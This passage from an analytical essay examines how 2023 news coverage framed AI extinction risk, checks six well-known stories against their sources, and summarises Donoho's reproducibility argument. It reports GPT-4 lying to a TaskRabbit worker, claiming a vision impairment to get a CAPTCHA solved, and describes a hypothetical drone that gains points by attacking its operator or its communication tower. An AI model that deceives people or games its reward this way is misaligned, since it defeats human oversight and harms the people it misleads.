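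These percentages are too crude to measure coverage of AI doom. A sentence about AI software that catches credit-card thieves would count as a danger sentence, even though the AI is preventing the harm. The researchers therefore drew 200 danger sentences at random from each period, and two researchers classified every sentence. The table gives the lower and higher of their two counts.

| What the sentence was about | Before the launch (of 200) | After the launch (of 200) |
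|---|---|---|
| AI as a danger to humanity, including extinction | 21–23 | 33–35 |
| AI as a danger in some broad or unspecified way | 26–32 | 56–61 |
| AI as a threat to jobs | 5–6 | 11–16 |
| Crime and cheating with AI | 4–9 | 16–17 |
| Specific reported cases of harm | 0–6 | 7–11 |
| AI in a positive role, usually as a protection against danger | 56–58 | 29–35 |
| Neutral, balanced or unclear | 74–80 | 36–37 |

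The share of these sentences about danger to humanity rose from about 11% to about 17%, though with samples this small, some of that rise may be chance. Sentences that presented AI as a danger of any kind roughly doubled, so the portion of them about danger to humanity fell from a third to a quarter. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute most of the gloomier tone to fraud and abuse, but in their own counts the largest increase is in sentences that mention "AI risks" without naming one. These are hard to classify because a reader who has just heard Yudkowsky on a podcast may take them to be about extinction, while a teacher may think of essays written by ChatGPT.

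The published counts also give a rough upper limit on the share of all AI coverage that concerned danger. In the later six months, the program found 8,146 danger frames in 43,390 sentences about AI. If every frame was in a separate sentence, just under a fifth of the sentences mentioned danger, and about 3% concerned danger to humanity. The same calculation for the earlier six months puts danger to humanity at less than 2%. The true shares are probably lower because many sentences contain more than one danger frame, although the program skipped sentences that referred to AI only as "it" or "the technology". The number of sentences about danger to humanity rose perhaps fifteenfold, mostly because there were so many more articles.

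The share of articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, stayed at about 1.9%, with 15 such articles before the launch and 100 after it. Ryazanov and colleagues had not expected this. Popular sites wrote much more about AI after the launch, and more anxiously, but they did not devote a larger share of that coverage to AGI, on which most extinction arguments depend.

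The mix of outlets also changed. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample predate the launch, and the number from the five Indian sites rose about tenfold, from a handful. Some of the difference between the two periods may therefore be a difference between sites that had covered AI for years and sites that had just started.

The researchers also left out sites that require a subscription, because their articles are hard to collect. That removed the *New York Times*, where the Sydney column and the news of Hinton's departure first appeared. Popular sites repeat such stories, so the sample still shows much of what a general reader saw, but not how the papers that broke the stories covered AI.

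### What the samples miss after May 2023

Ryazanov and colleagues stopped collecting on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. Their sample includes coverage of the pause letter and the Senate hearing, but almost none of the reaction to the statement and nothing about the *TIME* cover in June or the Bletchley summit in November. The share of sentences about a danger to humanity was very likely higher in June than in the months before, but their data end too early to show how long it stayed high.

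*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers all of 2023 in a larger sample of 31,252 articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that reported a harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model agreed well with the researchers on the 300 examples they had sorted by hand.

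About 40% of the articles, 12,385 in all, reported a harm. An article could fall into several categories, and across the six countries the shares of these 12,385 articles work out as follows:

- 36% reported social, economic or environmental harms, such as job losses and rising inequality.
- 33% reported deliberate misuse, such as disinformation, fraud and cyberattacks.
- 20% reported discrimination or toxic content.
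- 19% reported failures or limitations in the safety of AI systems.
- 19% reported misinformation that AI systems spread without anyone intending it.
- 15% reported harms to privacy and security.
- 9% reported over-reliance on AI or a loss of human control over decisions.

Extinction has no category of its own. The closest is safety failures, which includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, as well as unreliable chatbots and programs whose decisions nobody can explain. The category made up less than 8% of the 31,252 articles, so stories about AI escaping human control cannot have made up more than that. This limit leaves out stories about a terrorist who uses AI to make a deadly virus, which the model would have classified as misuse.

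Allaham and colleagues do not break down the results by year. Their sample covers almost three years, from eleven months before ChatGPT's release to the autumn of 2024, so a burst of extinction stories in the summer of 2023 would barely change the average. The search terms also included driverless cars, facial recognition and virtual reality, which have little to do with extinction, so the share concerning extinction was probably higher among articles about chatbots.

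### Headlines look more frightening than articles

Researchers who read only headlines report higher figures. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected 671 headlines about AI from British newspapers between 1 January and 30 May 2023 and grouped them by theme. The monthly count rose from 38 in January to 195 in May, almost as many as the articles Nerlich found on AI and existential risk in sixteen years.

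The largest category, "impending danger", contained 37% of the headlines. Another 26% explained what the technology was or announced a product, 13% described something useful it could do, and 11% described mistakes or misuse. About 8% covered reporters' experiments with chatbots and attempts at comedy, including a ChatGPT stand-up routine. The remaining 5% fit none of these categories.

The 37% of headlines that Roe and Perkins class as impending danger include warnings about harms other than extinction. One of their three printed examples is "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", from the *Daily Mail*. A second announces Musk's plan for a rival chatbot and mentions his warning of "annihilation" only in its second half. The third, from the *Telegraph*, reports the fear of "significant harm" that Altman expressed at the Senate hearing, without specifying who would be harmed.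 Extinction must account for less than 37%, but the published categories don't show how much less. The sorting was also not entirely consistent. Roe and Perkins write that *The Times* had no headlines about AI's failures, but one of their examples of that theme is a *Times* headline about a chatbot that failed a French philosophy exam.

The British headlines appear to have covered everyday uses of AI and product news more than extinction. Explanations, useful applications, experiments and jokes together make up 47% of them. Business news has no theme of its own, and much of it is in the explanatory group, alongside items such as Snapchat's new chatbot.

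Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) used a similar method in *An Alien in the Newsroom* and found more positive coverage. They studied 1,682 headlines published between June 2022 and May 2023 by one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Software that classifies the emotion of a text rated more headlines positive than negative both before and after ChatGPT's launch, although the positive share fell by about a quarter and the negative share rose by more than half.

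They put little trust in those labels. A headline about AI that detects breast cancer in poor women could strike one reader as hopeful and another as grim. Instead, they built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline, such as question marks, references to the future, verbs that make AI sound human, and mentions of topics like obsolescence or loss of control. After the launch, the index fell by 6.8% in the national papers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones.

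Much of the increase in the regional figure may come from a change in which papers supplied the headlines. *La Voz de Galicia*, a Spanish paper with the calmest headlines of the ten, supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before the launch and only about a third afterwards, because the other four regional papers had hardly covered AI until then. Sanguinetti and Palomo attribute its calmer tone to its steady coverage of AI, often through local people and projects. The regional papers that suddenly began covering AI had more anxious headlines. The index does not measure extinction talk, though, since a headline with several pronouns and a question mark can score high without mentioning any danger.

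A count of headlines may reflect what the public took away better than a count of full articles, because many people read only the headline. But subeditors write headlines to attract attention, sometimes at the cost of accuracy, and an article that opens with "annihilation" may spend most of its length on a company's product plans.

### Countries and politics

In Britain, a newspaper's politics made little difference to how often its headlines warned of danger. Roe and Perkins classified 32% of the headlines in the left-leaning *Guardian* as "impending danger", and 34% of those in the right-leaning *Telegraph*. The share varied more across individual newspapers, from 29% in the *Daily Mail* to 50% in the *Daily Star*, though each of those two contributed only a few dozen headlines. In 2018, by contrast, Brennen and colleagues studied 760 British articles and found that right-leaning outlets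 emphasised economics and national security, while left-leaning ones emphasised discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins suggest that their sample may have been too small, and the five months it covered too short, to show such a division.

American outlets differed more clearly. Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 US news sites by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among articles that reported harms, 43% on right-wing sites concerned misuse, compared with 36% on left-wing sites. For discrimination or toxic content, the shares were 36% and 25%. Both sides wrote about bias but often meant opposite things by it. Right-wing sites complained of chatbots that favoured liberal sources, and of Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-wing sites reported on mortgage software that discriminated against non-white applicants and the arrest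 of a pregnant woman whom facial recognition had misidentified.

When covering AI safety, left-wing sites tended to write about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing sites wrote more about AI that might "annihilate humankind" or take control of civilisation. This is the most direct evidence of a political difference in extinction coverage, but it rests on quoted examples instead of a count, and sites rated right-wing supplied only about 6% of the American articles. Several of those sites, such as Hot Air and RedState, publish mainly political commentary.

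The types of harm reported differed moderately between countries. Social and economic harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles that reported harms and 25% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse was the most common category in Britain and Australia, at 38% and 39%. The category that includes loss of control ranged from 14% in Australia to 21% in Israel. The South African and Israeli figures are the least certain, because each country's are based on fewer than 300 articles, most of them from a single newspaper.

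### Whom journalists quoted

Quotations from people in authority became more common after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of frames for making a statement grew by more than a third, and the share for leadership, which the titles of chief executives and ministers often trigger, grew by about 70%. They infer that company heads and politicians had gained influence over the discussion. They did not check who was speaking in each case, and some of the new speakers were chatbots, because reporters had begun to write that an AI "said" something.

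The inference fits what was known about earlier coverage. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, Brennen and colleagues studied thirty years of British and American news and found that the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the attention given to such experts, and that only 6% of the experts were women. Experts from industry also had an advantage over those from universities. Reporting was concentrated, too. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman examined from four outlets over eleven years, and he also wrote the *New York Times* article on Hinton's resignation.

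In her London School of Economics master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) asks who promotes the idea of AI as an existential risk in British news and whose views are missing. She uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of an article's wording, how it was produced and circulated, and the power relations around it. She argues that powerful institutions find it easier to reach journalists and can set the terms of an interview, while newsrooms that depend on audience figures have a reason to choose fear and novelty. A myth about a technology can also raise the value of the companies that make it.

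Horváthová chose articles that marked significant moments in the debate. This suits her purpose, but these articles are more dramatic than the average AI story, so they can show how an extinction story works but not how common it was. In her account of the background, she also makes the common mistake of saying that Kurzweil predicted human-level computers for 2045, which is his date for the Singularity. Calling the extinction claim a myth, in her sense of a story that hides conflict and serves somebody's interests, does not settle whether it is true.

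João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied three quality newspapers, the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, from June 2020 to September 2023. That period includes the first four months after the extinction statement. They found more doubt and conflict in the coverage than the usual complaint about media hype suggests, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Journalists in all three papers showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over what AI should become, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Fear of extinction was part of this struggle, in which the reporters also had a role.

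Magalhães and Smit criticise a shared assumption that they call "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers treated the arrival of powerful AI as certain and only its consequences as open. An article in which AI might cure cancer or might end humanity can look balanced while still assuming that powerful AI will arrive. Magalhães thinks journalists served the interests of the large technology companies by framing AI this way, and should have given more space to people who had long called for resistance to how companies develop and introduce AI.

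## Did well-known stories of 2023 misreport their sources?

Counts of articles and headlines do not measure accuracy, but readers can check six of the year's best-known AI stories against their sources. Each source is a talk, an interview, a poll, a test or a set of measurements. In all six cases, much of the coverage was more alarming than the evidence behind it. Reporters were not always to blame. They repeated roughly what their source had published in two cases, the stories about a drone killing its operator and a date for the Singularity.

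### The drone that killed its operator

In early June, news sites reported that a US Air Force drone controlled by AI had killed its human operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat in London on 23 and 24 May. The Society later posted a summary. Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* notes that the passage on Hamilton had the heading "Is Skynet here already?", after the AI system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

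Gizmodo Australia reproduced the original wording, in which "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone" set out to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying missiles, so it treated the operator's refusals as an obstacle and attacked the operator. Hamilton added that when the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* called this a test and PC Gamer called it a simulation, just as the Society had. Even in this version, nobody died, because the operator was simulated.

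By 3 June newspapers were reporting that Hamilton "misspoke", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023) records. He had meant a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he told the Society, in a correction that Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduced. He added that the air force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. But he stood by the lesson and thought nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

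An invented example shows what he meant. A program earns ten points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids four of the strikes. An obedient program scores 60. A program that kills the operator first can destroy all ten sites and score 100. If the designers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, that plan scores only 50, but a program that cuts the radio link instead still scores 100. AI researchers have recorded many milder cases in which a program earned its points in a way its designers had not intended.

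Killing the operator would raise the drone's score only if the drone could fire without receiving an instruction. A drone that needed permission for every strike could score no more points after killing the only person able to give it, and in the Society's summary the human had the final decision. The programmers would also have to include the operator in the simulation as something a missile could hit. Hamilton's example is a fair warning about badly chosen scores, but it is not evidence that any air force had a drone that behaved this way.

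### "Two years to save the world"

Matt Clifford, who was advising Rishi Sunak on the government's AI taskforce, gave an interview to the British channel TalkTV in early June. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) opened with his view that within two years AI could lead to advances that "kill many humans". Verdict, a business technology site, added that society might have "just two years to save the world from it".

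Clifford had talked about two different dangers. He called even the near-term risks "pretty scary", and his examples did not require a superhuman machine. IET, the British engineering institution, quotes him as saying "You can use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons", and he also mentioned large cyberattacks. He also worried that companies might build systems so powerful that people would struggle to control them, unless governments regulated the producers globally. He placed the idea that AI could overtake human intelligence in two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum", meaning among the earliest dates anyone was proposing. Verdict printed this qualification too, a few lines below its deadline.

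The phrase about saving the world combined the larger danger with the earliest date. It also blurred the difference between many deaths and extinction, though an engineered virus might kill millions of people without threatening the species. After the reports appeared, Clifford said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to IET. His warning about weapons still stands as a warning about misuse, which does not depend on a Singularity or on AI escaping control.

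In late September the *Telegraph*'s headline about Sunak's fears shortened the deadline to one year. Such a headline is harder to check than one about a broadcast interview, but Sunak gave no such deadline in his calmer speech a month later. He also said then that Britain would not rush to regulate, which would be a strange policy if he believed the deadline.

### "Half of AI researchers"

One of the most quoted statistics of 2023 was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris used it in "The AI Dilemma", where he described "a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct" because people could not control AI. BroBible left out the 10% in its headline, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*.

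The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some incomplete, a response rate of 17%. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of its questions. One question asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so about half of those who answered gave that figure or higher. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 162 people answered this question.

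Harris's version omitted the second half of the question. A respondent who expected humanity to survive under permanent machine rule could have answered 90%, and would have counted in his statistic as expecting extinction.

Harris also used the question that drew the higher answers. AI Impacts asked another 149 people for the probability that AI advances would cause the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5%. This wider question should have drawn answers at least as high, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be due to chance, since different people received each question, or to a common tendency to find a specific scenario more believable than a general one. If Harris had quoted the wider question, he would have said that half of the researchers saw a chance of 5% or more.

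A third question better supports the statistic. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report 559 answers. Of these respondents, 48% assigned at least 10% to the worst outcome and a quarter assigned it 0%, so about three-quarters thought an extremely bad outcome *could* happen. Taken literally, BroBible's headline may have understated how many researchers considered it possible, although readers probably took it to mean that half of them expected extinction.

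Critics concentrated on the size of the sample. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or higher. The article objects to presenting those 81 people, some of them students, as half of all AI researchers. The objection is partly right. A *New York Times* essay by Harris, Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that over 700 people were surveyed, without mentioning that most of them never saw the question. But pollsters routinely draw conclusions about millions of people from small samples. If the 162 had been a random sample, the true share would probably lie within about eight percentage points of 50%.

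The low response rate is a bigger problem, because the people who replied may have been unusually worried about AI or interested in it. In the most extreme case, where nobody who ignored the survey would have answered 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted would be less than 9%. There is no evidence that the bias was nearly that large. AI Impacts explains in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* that it usually offered money for a completed survey, $50 in the final round, so that people without strong feelings about AI would also take part. The group's *FAQ*, which defends its very similar 2023 survey, mentions another team's larger survey of AI researchers, which had a response rate of only 4%. When AI Impacts repeated the question about control in 2023, the median answer of 661 researchers was again 10%.

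Harris could accurately have said that about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. That is still a striking result.

### "42% of CEOs"

In mid-June, Matt Egan of CNN reported that 42% of the chief executives surveyed at a Yale event thought AI had "the potential to destroy humanity" in five to ten years. Yale professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, whose institute held the event online, gave CNN the results and called them "pretty dark and alarming". The 119 respondents included the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom.

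Fortune (2023) gives the full breakdown. The 42% consists of 34% (about 40 people) who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years and 8% (about 10) who thought it could within five. The other 58% (about 69) answered that this could never happen and that they were "not worried". A reporter with the same data could have written that most chief executives dismissed the danger entirely.

Some outlets then changed the result itself. Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* presented a possibility as a prediction. *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reported a percentage as a number of people and called the minority a "vast majority". It did report, as many others did not, that 42% of the executives considered the danger overblown. If the same 119 people answered both questions, at least 16% said that AI could never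 destroy humanity but did not call the risk overblown. They may have had other risks in mind, or not thought about either answer for long.

The poll covered executives who attended one professor's event, not a random sample of business leaders, so the percentages apply only to them. Most of them knew AI as customers rather than researchers. The poll came about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, so many were presumably repeating what they had recently read. The poll is reasonable evidence that the extinction claim had reached executives by June 2023, but very weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

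### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The document on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked for help. Cox quotes the exchange in *Vice*. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether they were talking to a robot. GPT-4 wrote, in reasoning meant for the testers, that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker, "No, I'm not a robot", and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

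News sites described the software as acting alone. Stealth Optional wrote that it "was let loose" to make "free decisions" and "simply hired a human". Futurism called the episode a "terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control".

The human testers contributed a great deal. They gave GPT-4 the task, suggested TaskRabbit, later reminded it that a person could solve the puzzle, asked it to reason aloud, and took steps on the web that it could not take itself. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay criticising a later retelling, asks how a program that can't solve a CAPTCHA could have found its way through an online payment system, and the answer is that it had help. Some of this was public almost at once, because the center's testing group, later named METR, posted more information in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* on 17 March 2023. OpenAI's document also reported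 nearly the opposite of an AI escaping control, since GPT-4 had been ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without human help.

GPT-4 did, however, come up with the lie itself, without any suggestion from the testers that it should deceive the worker. Futurism also got this wrong. It reported that someone had "prompted" the model not to reveal that it was a robot, but in OpenAI's account those words were part of the model's own reasoning. The article therefore exaggerated how independently GPT-4 had acted and missed the one thing it had done without a hint. The exchange shows that a language model could choose deception as a means to a goal that people had given it, which is what matters most to researchers who worry about losing control of AI. A single exchange cannot show how often GPT-4 would deceive people.

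### The Singularity "within seven years"

The headline "Artificial Intelligence May Hit The Singularity Within 7 Years, Researchers Claim" is still on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. The researchers worked for Translated, a translation company in Rome, and had measured how quickly professional translators could correct machine translations.

Translated uses a measure it calls "Time to Edit", the time a translator spends checking and correcting a machine-translated passage, divided by the number of words. The company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes records of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The Next Web (2023) reported that the average Time to Edit fell from around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023. Checking another professional's translation takes about 1 second per word, and the company expected machine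 translation to reach that mark in "around five years".

The arithmetic is correct if the trend is a straight line. The time fell by 1.5 seconds in about seven years, or 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining second would take 4.7 years, until the second half of 2027. Other reports of the same data gave six or seven years, and Translated's chief executive, Marco Trombetti, later used 2028, according to Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear*.

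But the line cannot stay straight for long. It would reach zero 4.7 years after reaching the human mark of 1 second, meaning that editing took no time. If editing time instead falls by the same percentage every year, a curve through the same two points, 3.5 seconds and 2 seconds, takes 8.7 more years to reach 1 second. Or the gap between machines and the human mark might shrink by the same percentage every year. It fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 second in the first seven years, so it would still be 0.4 seconds after seven more, and would never quite close. Logrus Global, another translation company, similarly objected that further improvements will be harder and harder to achieve. Translated itself suspected that each step towards the human mark took exponentially more resources than the last, so its straight line depends on computing power and data continuing to grow.

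The comparison with people is also flawed. Translated removed from the machine data every sentence that needed no correction, but its human benchmark is the time it takes to check a translation that needs no editing. It therefore compared imperfect machine sentences with perfect human ones. It also used only data from six European languages for which machine translation already worked well.

If machine translation reaches 1 second per word, professionals will be able to check a machine's translation as quickly as a colleague's. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance*, a trade magazine report, drew only that conclusion. Reaching 1 second per word would not show whether a Singularity is coming, because I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design better machines. A translation program may match the best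 translators without being able to design anything. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

Translated links editing time to the Singularity by arguing that translation requires an accurate model of reality, so solving it would be the closest thing to general intelligence. Some AI researchers think that perfect translation of every possible text would require general intelligence, but editing time on ordinary commercial work does not test for that. A program may translate manuals and brochures very well without understanding the world as people do. Human-level intelligence is also not the same as the Singularity.

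In this case the company itself, not the headline writers, made the leap from checking times to human-level AI. In its technical account, the company used "point of singularity" for the moment when the two checking times match. But in a press release of 20 December 2022, Translated (2022) claimed to have measured the speed of progress towards a singularity at which "AI will equal human intelligence". In another version of the announcement, it presented this measurement as a first in history. Futurism did notice that this bold conclusion rested mainly on one number. In the technical account, the company also wrote that "Machines won't ever replace humans", and predicted at least ten times as many requests for professional translation.

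The story was still circulating in August 2025, when the blog survival8 (2025) presented it as one of the first attempts to predict the approach of the Singularity from real data. The data are real and show that machine translation, as used by professional translators, improved steadily between 2015 and 2022.

### Where the errors came from

The errors fall into four kinds, and they did not all start in newsrooms.

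| Kind of error | Examples | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost conditions | Clifford's "bullish end of the spectrum"; "disempowerment" in the survey question; the testers' help for GPT-4 | Reporters, and public speakers such as Harris |
| Small or unrepresentative samples | 162 researchers; 119 chief executives at one event | Reporters and speakers who generalised from them |
| A hypothetical told as an event | The drone | Hamilton and the Royal Aeronautical Society |
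| A narrow measure given a broad meaning | Editing time as a countdown to the Singularity | Translated |

Reporters could have restored most of the missing conditions with a few more words. To correct the drone story and the Singularity date, they would have had to doubt a professional society or a company's research team, and call someone before publishing.

Six chosen cases cannot show how common such errors were. These stories are well known partly because people challenged them, and accurate reports rarely attract corrections. To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to check a random sample of the year's stories against their sources. The researchers who counted the coverage of 2023 did not do this; they sorted articles by theme and tone.

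## What is the argument that these stories mistake the source of AI progress?

Donoho, who teaches statistics at Stanford University, argues that a news story about GPT-4 could be accurate in every detail and still give readers the wrong explanation for what they had seen. He agrees that AI improved startlingly fast in the decade before 2023, but he attributes the speed to the way researchers had learned to share their work. In his view, journalists and politicians attributed it to a mysterious power inside the machines, and many researchers gave too much credit to a single technique.

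Donoho posted *Data Science at the Singularity* in October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit. Within days, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023) that the main idea "makes sense". The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article in April 2024 with 16 discussions. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists them.

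### The argument in six steps

1. Within about a decade, computers became far better at recognising images, translating languages, playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. In the same years, researchers in some fields gained almost instant access to one another's data and code, and competed in public contests with numerical scores.
3. A field that adopts all three practices improves much faster than a field that lacks even one of them.
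4. Machine learning adopted them more fully than any other field.
5. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and produced most of the famous results, was replaceable. Another technique would have improved in much the same way if as many people had worked on it under the same conditions.
6. The three practices therefore explain the pace of AI progress. Anyone who concludes from that pace that a hidden power has emerged inside AI, and that a Singularity is close, has mistaken the cause.

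The argument depends mostly on the claims that a field needs all three practices and that deep learning was replaceable. Donoho supports both with history and his almost fifty years of experience working with data. He does not measure how quickly scores rose in a sample of fields with and without the practices.

The conclusion also covers only where progress comes from. A dangerous AI system would be no safer because thousands of cooperating researchers had made it possible, so he needs further reasons to reject the extinction claim. He calls the chain of events that supposedly leads to death and destruction vague, though he doesn't examine the steps one by one. He gives much more space to arguing that neither bigger models nor automated research will produce a superhuman machine.

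### Data, code and contests

The first practice is for researchers to share their datasets online, where anyone can now download chest X-rays, measurements of the cosmic microwave background or records of Uber journeys. The second is sharing code, so that others can repeat the whole computation exactly. The third is the challenge problem, a contest with a shared dataset, a fixed numerical score and a public ranking of competitors. Donoho writes that organisers have run thousands of these contests, with millions of entries.

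Scientists who work with data have always wanted to check and reuse each other's work, but he argues that the time and effort required, which he calls friction, have fallen. Technology companies built a worldwide network of data centres to serve smartphones, and researchers could rent the same machines. A program can now fetch a dataset or a trained model with a single line of code, without anyone having to ask permission. A researcher who hears of a new result can be running the experiment, or an altered version, within minutes.

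Before this, readers of a scientific paper could usually hope for no more than what he calls "in-principle reproducibility". The authors shared some of their data and code and described the rest in the text. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps and decisions that the authors had forgotten to mention, so experienced researchers came to distrust results from other groups. Open-source software did not solve the problem by itself, because repeating a computation means rebuilding the entire environment it ran in, including the right version of every program.

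When all three practices are present and almost effortless, the result is frictionless reproducibility. The table shows what he says goes wrong when a field has only two of them.

| Missing practice | What researchers cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge problems | Agree on a task and say who did it better | Exploratory data analysis |
| Code sharing | Build on their competitors' methods | The Netflix prize; US military contests in biometrics |
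| Data sharing | Test their methods on the same data | Clinical research on human subjects |

The Netflix prize offered $1 million for better predictions of how customers would rate films. Competitors had the same data and could see the ranking, but most teams did not publish their code, even after the contest ended. A team that fell behind knew that another team had found an improvement, but not what it was.

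In clinical research, patient privacy makes it difficult to compare programs. Suppose one hospital reports that its program correctly predicts 80% of readmissions, and another reports 70% with a different program. Even if both publish their code, an outsider cannot run the two programs on the same patients, so nobody can tell whether the first program is better or its patients are easier to predict. The field does not lack effort, since medical researchers publish about a million clinical papers a year.

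The need for contests is less obvious, and Donoho accepted it against his own inclinations. He says that by 1995 he could have predicted today's sharing of data and code. But he had grown up with a looser idea of a data challenge, where an entrant might win by finding an interesting way to look at the data. He had supplied a dataset for a challenge at a statistics conference in 1983. His thinking had changed by the time of his earlier survey of the field (Donoho, 2017), which lists the "Common Task Framework", another name for much the same kind of scored contest.

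### Copying, adjusting and outdoing

A contest gives many researchers the same goal and reduces each contribution to a number that others can check. Suppose, to invent an example, that teams are competing to detect pneumonia in X-rays:

1. One team publishes a program that gets 20% of the images wrong.
2. A second team downloads it, runs it and gets 20% as well, so it trusts the result.
3. The second team changes how the program adjusts the brightness of the images. The error falls to 18%, and the team publishes the new version.
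4. A third team sees the ranking, takes the improved program and combines it with an idea from its own failed entry. The error falls to 17%.
5. The first team now starts from the third team's program.

Teams in this cycle don't have to persuade anyone that an idea is good, because everyone can judge it by its score. They also get many more attempts. If 100 teams each need three months to rebuild a rival's program before they can change it, they try 400 ideas a year, compared with 5,200 if each team can test one idea a week.

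Donoho calls a community that works this way a "frictionless research exchange". Its researchers share data, code and results and jointly discover which methods work, much as traders on a financial exchange jointly discover a price. He insists that the community is essential. A solitary researcher can publish flawless code that nobody uses, and a contest without shared code can reward random adjustments that happened to suit the test data. Others can tell that this happened only if they can inspect the winning entry.

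The linguist Mark Liberman noticed in some of the earliest contests how strongly a ranking held people's attention. Contestants changed their model, submitted new answers, checked their rank and tried again. Many mathematicians, including Donoho at first, found it hard to accept that a science could run this way, with few theorems to explain why its methods worked.

He admits that the system has biases. Researchers may favour deep learning partly because its shared code is polished and convenient, even for tables of numbers, where older methods based on decision trees make more sense. They also give little credit to a method that does nearly as well as the leader with far less computing. These biases matter for his argument because a community that follows convenience can improve quickly in a direction it chose for poor reasons.

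### Speech recognition, proteins and Seurat

The contests began long before deep learning. From the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded competitions in speech processing and later in recognising faces and other physical features. The US standards institute, NIST, often collected the data and ran the tests, and some winners received research contracts. According to Donoho, through such contests computers repeatedly went from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints, irises, voices and text, using several generations of older techniques.

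Some DARPA contests let competitors keep their methods secret, which is why his table also lists the biometric ones as an example of failure. The two uses are compatible if contests without shared code still bring progress, but more slowly. He gives no figures for how much the missing code slowed progress.

Biologists have held a contest called CASP about every two years since 1994, in which entrants predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Predictions improved gradually for decades with little publicity. Then DeepMind entered with AlphaFold and won, and many people heard of the contest for the first time. Donoho complains that DeepMind "deployed overwhelming computational resources, got their win" and received the applause. The contest had indeed supplied the task, the measure of success and a community that had worked on both for years. But Donoho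 also writes in his introduction that performance "jumped markedly" once machine-learning researchers brought new ideas, and a sudden jump by one well-funded company is a poor example of progress through sharing.

Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into categories, by a clear margin. Companies then hired thousands of specialists at very high salaries, and researchers around the world built on the winning design.

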